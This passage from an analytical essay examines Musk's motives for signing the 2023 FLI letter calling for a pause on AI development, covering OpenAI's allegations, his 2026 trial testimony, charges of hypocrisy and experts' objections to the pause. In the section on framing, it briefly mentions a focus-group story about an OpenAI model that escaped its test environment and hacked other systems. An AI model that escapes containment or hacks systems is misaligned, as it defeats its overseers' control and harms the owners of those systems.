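Musk was certainly starting a rival to OpenAI. Registering a company doesn't show that work has begun, but xAI had Grok ready by November 2023, so work on it must have started well before then. OpenAI alleges that Musk spent the months before the July announcement recruiting researchers. Its account of what provoked him is less convincing. Its lawyers list GPT-4 among the successes that Musk "could not tolerate", but he registered X.AI Corp. several days before GPT-4 came out. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is more likely to have provoked him.

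A pause would also hardly have affected xAI, because a newcomer could still have trained models up to GPT-4's level. *Grok This*, a blog post about Grok's launch, reports that xAI itself placed the model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A six-month pause starting in late March would have ended before xAI had built anything the pause covered.

It is harder to say how much Musk would have gained. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 during the pause, and every laboratory behind it would have had the same six months to catch up, including Google and Stability AI, whose chief executive, Emad Mostaque, also signed. Musk would have been one of several beneficiaries, and in March 2023 he was far behind most of the others.

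The argument that Musk signed the letter because a pause would benefit him is weaker. He funded FLI's research programme on AI safety in early 2015, months before he helped to launch OpenAI that December, so his worry about AI predates his rivalry with the company. And if he thought the pause was futile, as he later claimed, he can't have been counting on the delay. He could still have wanted something else from the letter, such as making OpenAI look reckless.

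OpenAI's best evidence of Musk's bad faith is a demand for documents that was separate from the letter. OpenAI alleges that a few weeks after the letter appeared, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential company documents on his behalf, presenting him as a concerned former donor and director without disclosing that he was building a competitor. If that is accurate, Musk hid his interest while asking for something he could have used. But this is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit, and Musk could have both feared the technology and wanted to beat his former partners at it.

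Even if Musk signed purely for gain, the fourth step fails, because FLI wrote the letter and thousands of other people signed it. OpenAI does not allege that Bengio or Russell had a stake in X.AI Corp. Musk's signature also doesn't make FLI's reasons for a pause, such as the race between laboratories and the lack of shared safety protocols, any better or worse.

Musk's motive matters to anyone who treated his signature as expert testimony. Readers who thought that he knew the industry from the inside, and that even he wanted it to stop, should have given his signature less weight after the registration came out. The registration was no reason for people who relied on Bengio's signature to change their minds.

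OpenAI's lawyers made the argument look stronger by blurring this distinction. They wrote that Musk "warned" of "profound risks to society and humanity", FLI's phrase from the letter, but their paragraph doesn't mention FLI or the other signatories. Anyone who learned about the letter from the filing would think that Musk had issued his own statement. If he had, his motive would be the main consideration in judging it.

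Tegmark replied to Reuters, "This is not about one company." FLI did address its request to all laboratories, although OpenAI, as the maker of GPT-4, was the one most likely to be affected first. But his reply concerns FLI's aims, and it can be true whatever Musk's motives were. Tegmark gave it about two weeks before the X.AI filing surfaced, so he may not have known that the company existed.

### What Musk said in court

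Musk faced questions about this in the spring of 2026, when he testified as the first witness in the trial of his suit against OpenAI in Oakland, California. *An "ongoing conversation" around open source* (Robertson, 2026), part of The Verge's live coverage, reports that OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, pressed him on his silence about xAI. Musk replied that the letter was non-binding and had hundreds of other signatories.

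Musk registered xAI before he signed the letter, according to OpenAI's filing. Robertson mistakenly wrote that he signed shortly before incorporating the company. The order matters because Musk would have had much less to disclose if he had signed before xAI existed.

His answer also doesn't explain why Musk kept quiet about starting a company. Musk was free to start one because the letter was non-binding, and he broke no obvious rule by not mentioning it, since signing an open letter carries no formal duty to declare interests. But readers deciding how seriously to take his signature would have wanted to know. The point about the hundreds of other signatories is a good one, but it is a better argument against the phrase "Musk's letter" than a defence of Musk's silence.

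The letter was a small part of Savitt's broader case. Over hours of questioning, he implied that Musk's fears about AI grew "whenever someone else had the wheel", in the words of Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI's filing supports him, alleging that in 2017 Musk demanded to be chief executive of a new for-profit OpenAI, with a majority of the shares and control of the board, and that he later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. In court, Musk argued that AI would be safe only if it were kept from people trying to make money from it, but he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

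The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had noticed the tension too. She told Musk's lawyers that, despite the risks, he was creating a company "in the exact same space", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). But she also told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity because the trial was not about them, so the court was not going to consider whether a pause had been a good idea.

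The jury did not settle why Musk signed the letter either. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. OpenAI won because the suit was late, so its theory about the letter remains an allegation.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that it was "pretty rich" for Musk to have signed. FLI had warned in the letter that AI could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth". Dori-Hacohen pointed to a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after Musk bought it, which the campaign group Common Cause and others had documented. Twitter was also about to start charging researchers for data, which she said had directly affected her laboratory's work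 on misinformation.

Dori-Hacohen's charge applies to Musk, but it can't count against what FLI wrote, because it assumes that misinformation is a serious harm, and she and FLI agree on that. If anything, Twitter under Musk is a fair example of what FLI meant when it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

*Grok This* makes a parallel charge about Tesla. The blogger thought Musk's concerns about AI "rang hollow" because Musk was so eager to avoid responsibility for the autonomous systems in his cars. The blogger credits Reuters with acknowledging this, but the quoted passage mentions only that Tesla uses AI for its autopilot.

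Tesla's driving software was far from the kind of AI that FLI wanted to pause, so Musk could sell it and sign the letter without contradicting himself. But the letter also asked for liability for harm that AI causes. A charge of inconsistency is stronger against a carmaker who signs that request while trying to avoid responsibility for his own software.

The same blogger was angrier about Grok, which xAI advertised as having a "rebellious streak" and answering "spicy" questions that other systems refuse. Grok did not breach the letter, because seven months had passed and the model was weaker than GPT-4. The blogger concedes this but dismisses it as pedantry. The blogger still has a point about sincerity, because Musk was alarmed by a race between laboratories and had just joined it with a product he sold partly on its lack of caution.

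Hypocrisy is relevant to the letter as evidence of how people will behave. If a signatory was starting a new laboratory while he asked others to slow down, a pause that relied on goodwill was unlikely to last. Musk's conduct is a reason to think that FLI was right to want verification, and to doubt that the companies would ever have volunteered for it.

### Objections that need no Musk

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This is a clear flaw in the letter's wording, and FLI only partly fixed it in its FAQ.

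Mitchell also objected to FLI's priorities. She thought it was ignoring the "active harms" that AI was already causing, and that its story about AI benefited "the supporters of FLI". The last remark is also a charge of self-interest, but it is aimed at a whole movement and would apply equally if Musk had not been involved.

She had standing to complain because FLI had cited her work. She had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models, with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four replied to FLI on 31 March in a joint statement, which PC Gamer quoted at length. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the harm comes from people and companies deploying automated systems now, and that regulators should work on transparency, accountability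 and exploitative labour practices.

Dori-Hacohen's main objection was similar, and more interesting than her remark about Musk. She had argued in her research that existing AI could already worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. If so, a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

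Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper meant claiming its authors' support for only one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter. So the experts cited in the letter were divided over which risks matter most.

Geoffrey Hinton's objection is harder to answer because he shared FLI's fears. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, but thought a pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as Mollman reported. Sundar Pichai of Google called pausing a collective action problem, meaning that each laboratory would lose by stopping alone even if all would be better off stopping together.

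FLI had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", not an American pause while China raced ahead. That answers Hinton's objection in principle but makes the request much harder to meet, since it would have needed an agreement between rival governments within months. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the idea "not plausibly implementable". This seems to me the best of the objections, and better drafting could not have solved the problem.

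Pichai and Gomez both ran companies that develop AI, so they had a commercial reason to oppose a pause. Anyone who dismisses the letter because Musk stood to gain from it should, by the same reasoning, dismiss their objections. Asking whether they were right about enforcement is more useful than judging their objections by their motives.

### What the framing changed

Nobody seems to have measured how Musk's name affected the letter's reception. In a simple experiment, researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same summary of the letter, attributed to Musk, FLI or Bengio depending on the group, and compare support for a pause. Without a test like this, claims that his name hurt or helped the letter's reception are guesses.

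The best-known early poll did not mention Musk. On 3 April 2023, five days after the story broke, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question mentioned "more than 1,000 technology leaders" and their fear of profound risks. Of those asked, 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

That wording gave people a reason to support a pause but none to oppose it. The pollsters then split a second sample into three groups, which saw no background, the supporters' case, or both sides. Support stayed between 58% and 61%. Telling people about the technology leaders therefore made little difference, though Musk provokes stronger feelings than a thousand unnamed people. The polls show that several days of headlines about him had not turned most Americans against a pause, though many may not have seen the headlines.

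*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, is the closest thing to a test of Musk as a messenger. It describes focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. In July 2026, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

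For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. This worked much better, but the firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, so the result doesn't establish that an actual incident persuades people more than a famous man's warning. Because the three executives appeared together, nobody can separate Musk's effect from Altman's or Amodei's. Musk's public image had also changed between March 2023 and 2026.

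Studies of news coverage don't isolate the effect of his name either. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) analysed 10,902 headlines about ChatGPT and AI. More than 65% of the most frequent words concerned big technology companies and the people around them, while jobs, ethics, diversity and similar subjects together made up about 6%. Headlines that put Musk first fit that pattern, so the letter might have been covered in much the same way with another executive's name at the top. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release. The letter and many other things may have contributed to that shift.

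Musk's name very probably drew attention from editors, and perhaps from other signatories. It also brought distrust, and Tegmark had to spend part of an interview about AI safety denying that he was helping Musk's business. It is unclear which effect was larger.

Musk's name also brought some attention to the letter's critics. Reuters and PC Gamer both put him in the headlines of articles about Mitchell's and Dori-Hacohen's objections, though hardly any of those objections concerned him. People who clicked on his name found an argument about present harms and vague thresholds, while people who read only the headline learned that experts objected to a Musk campaign, but not why.
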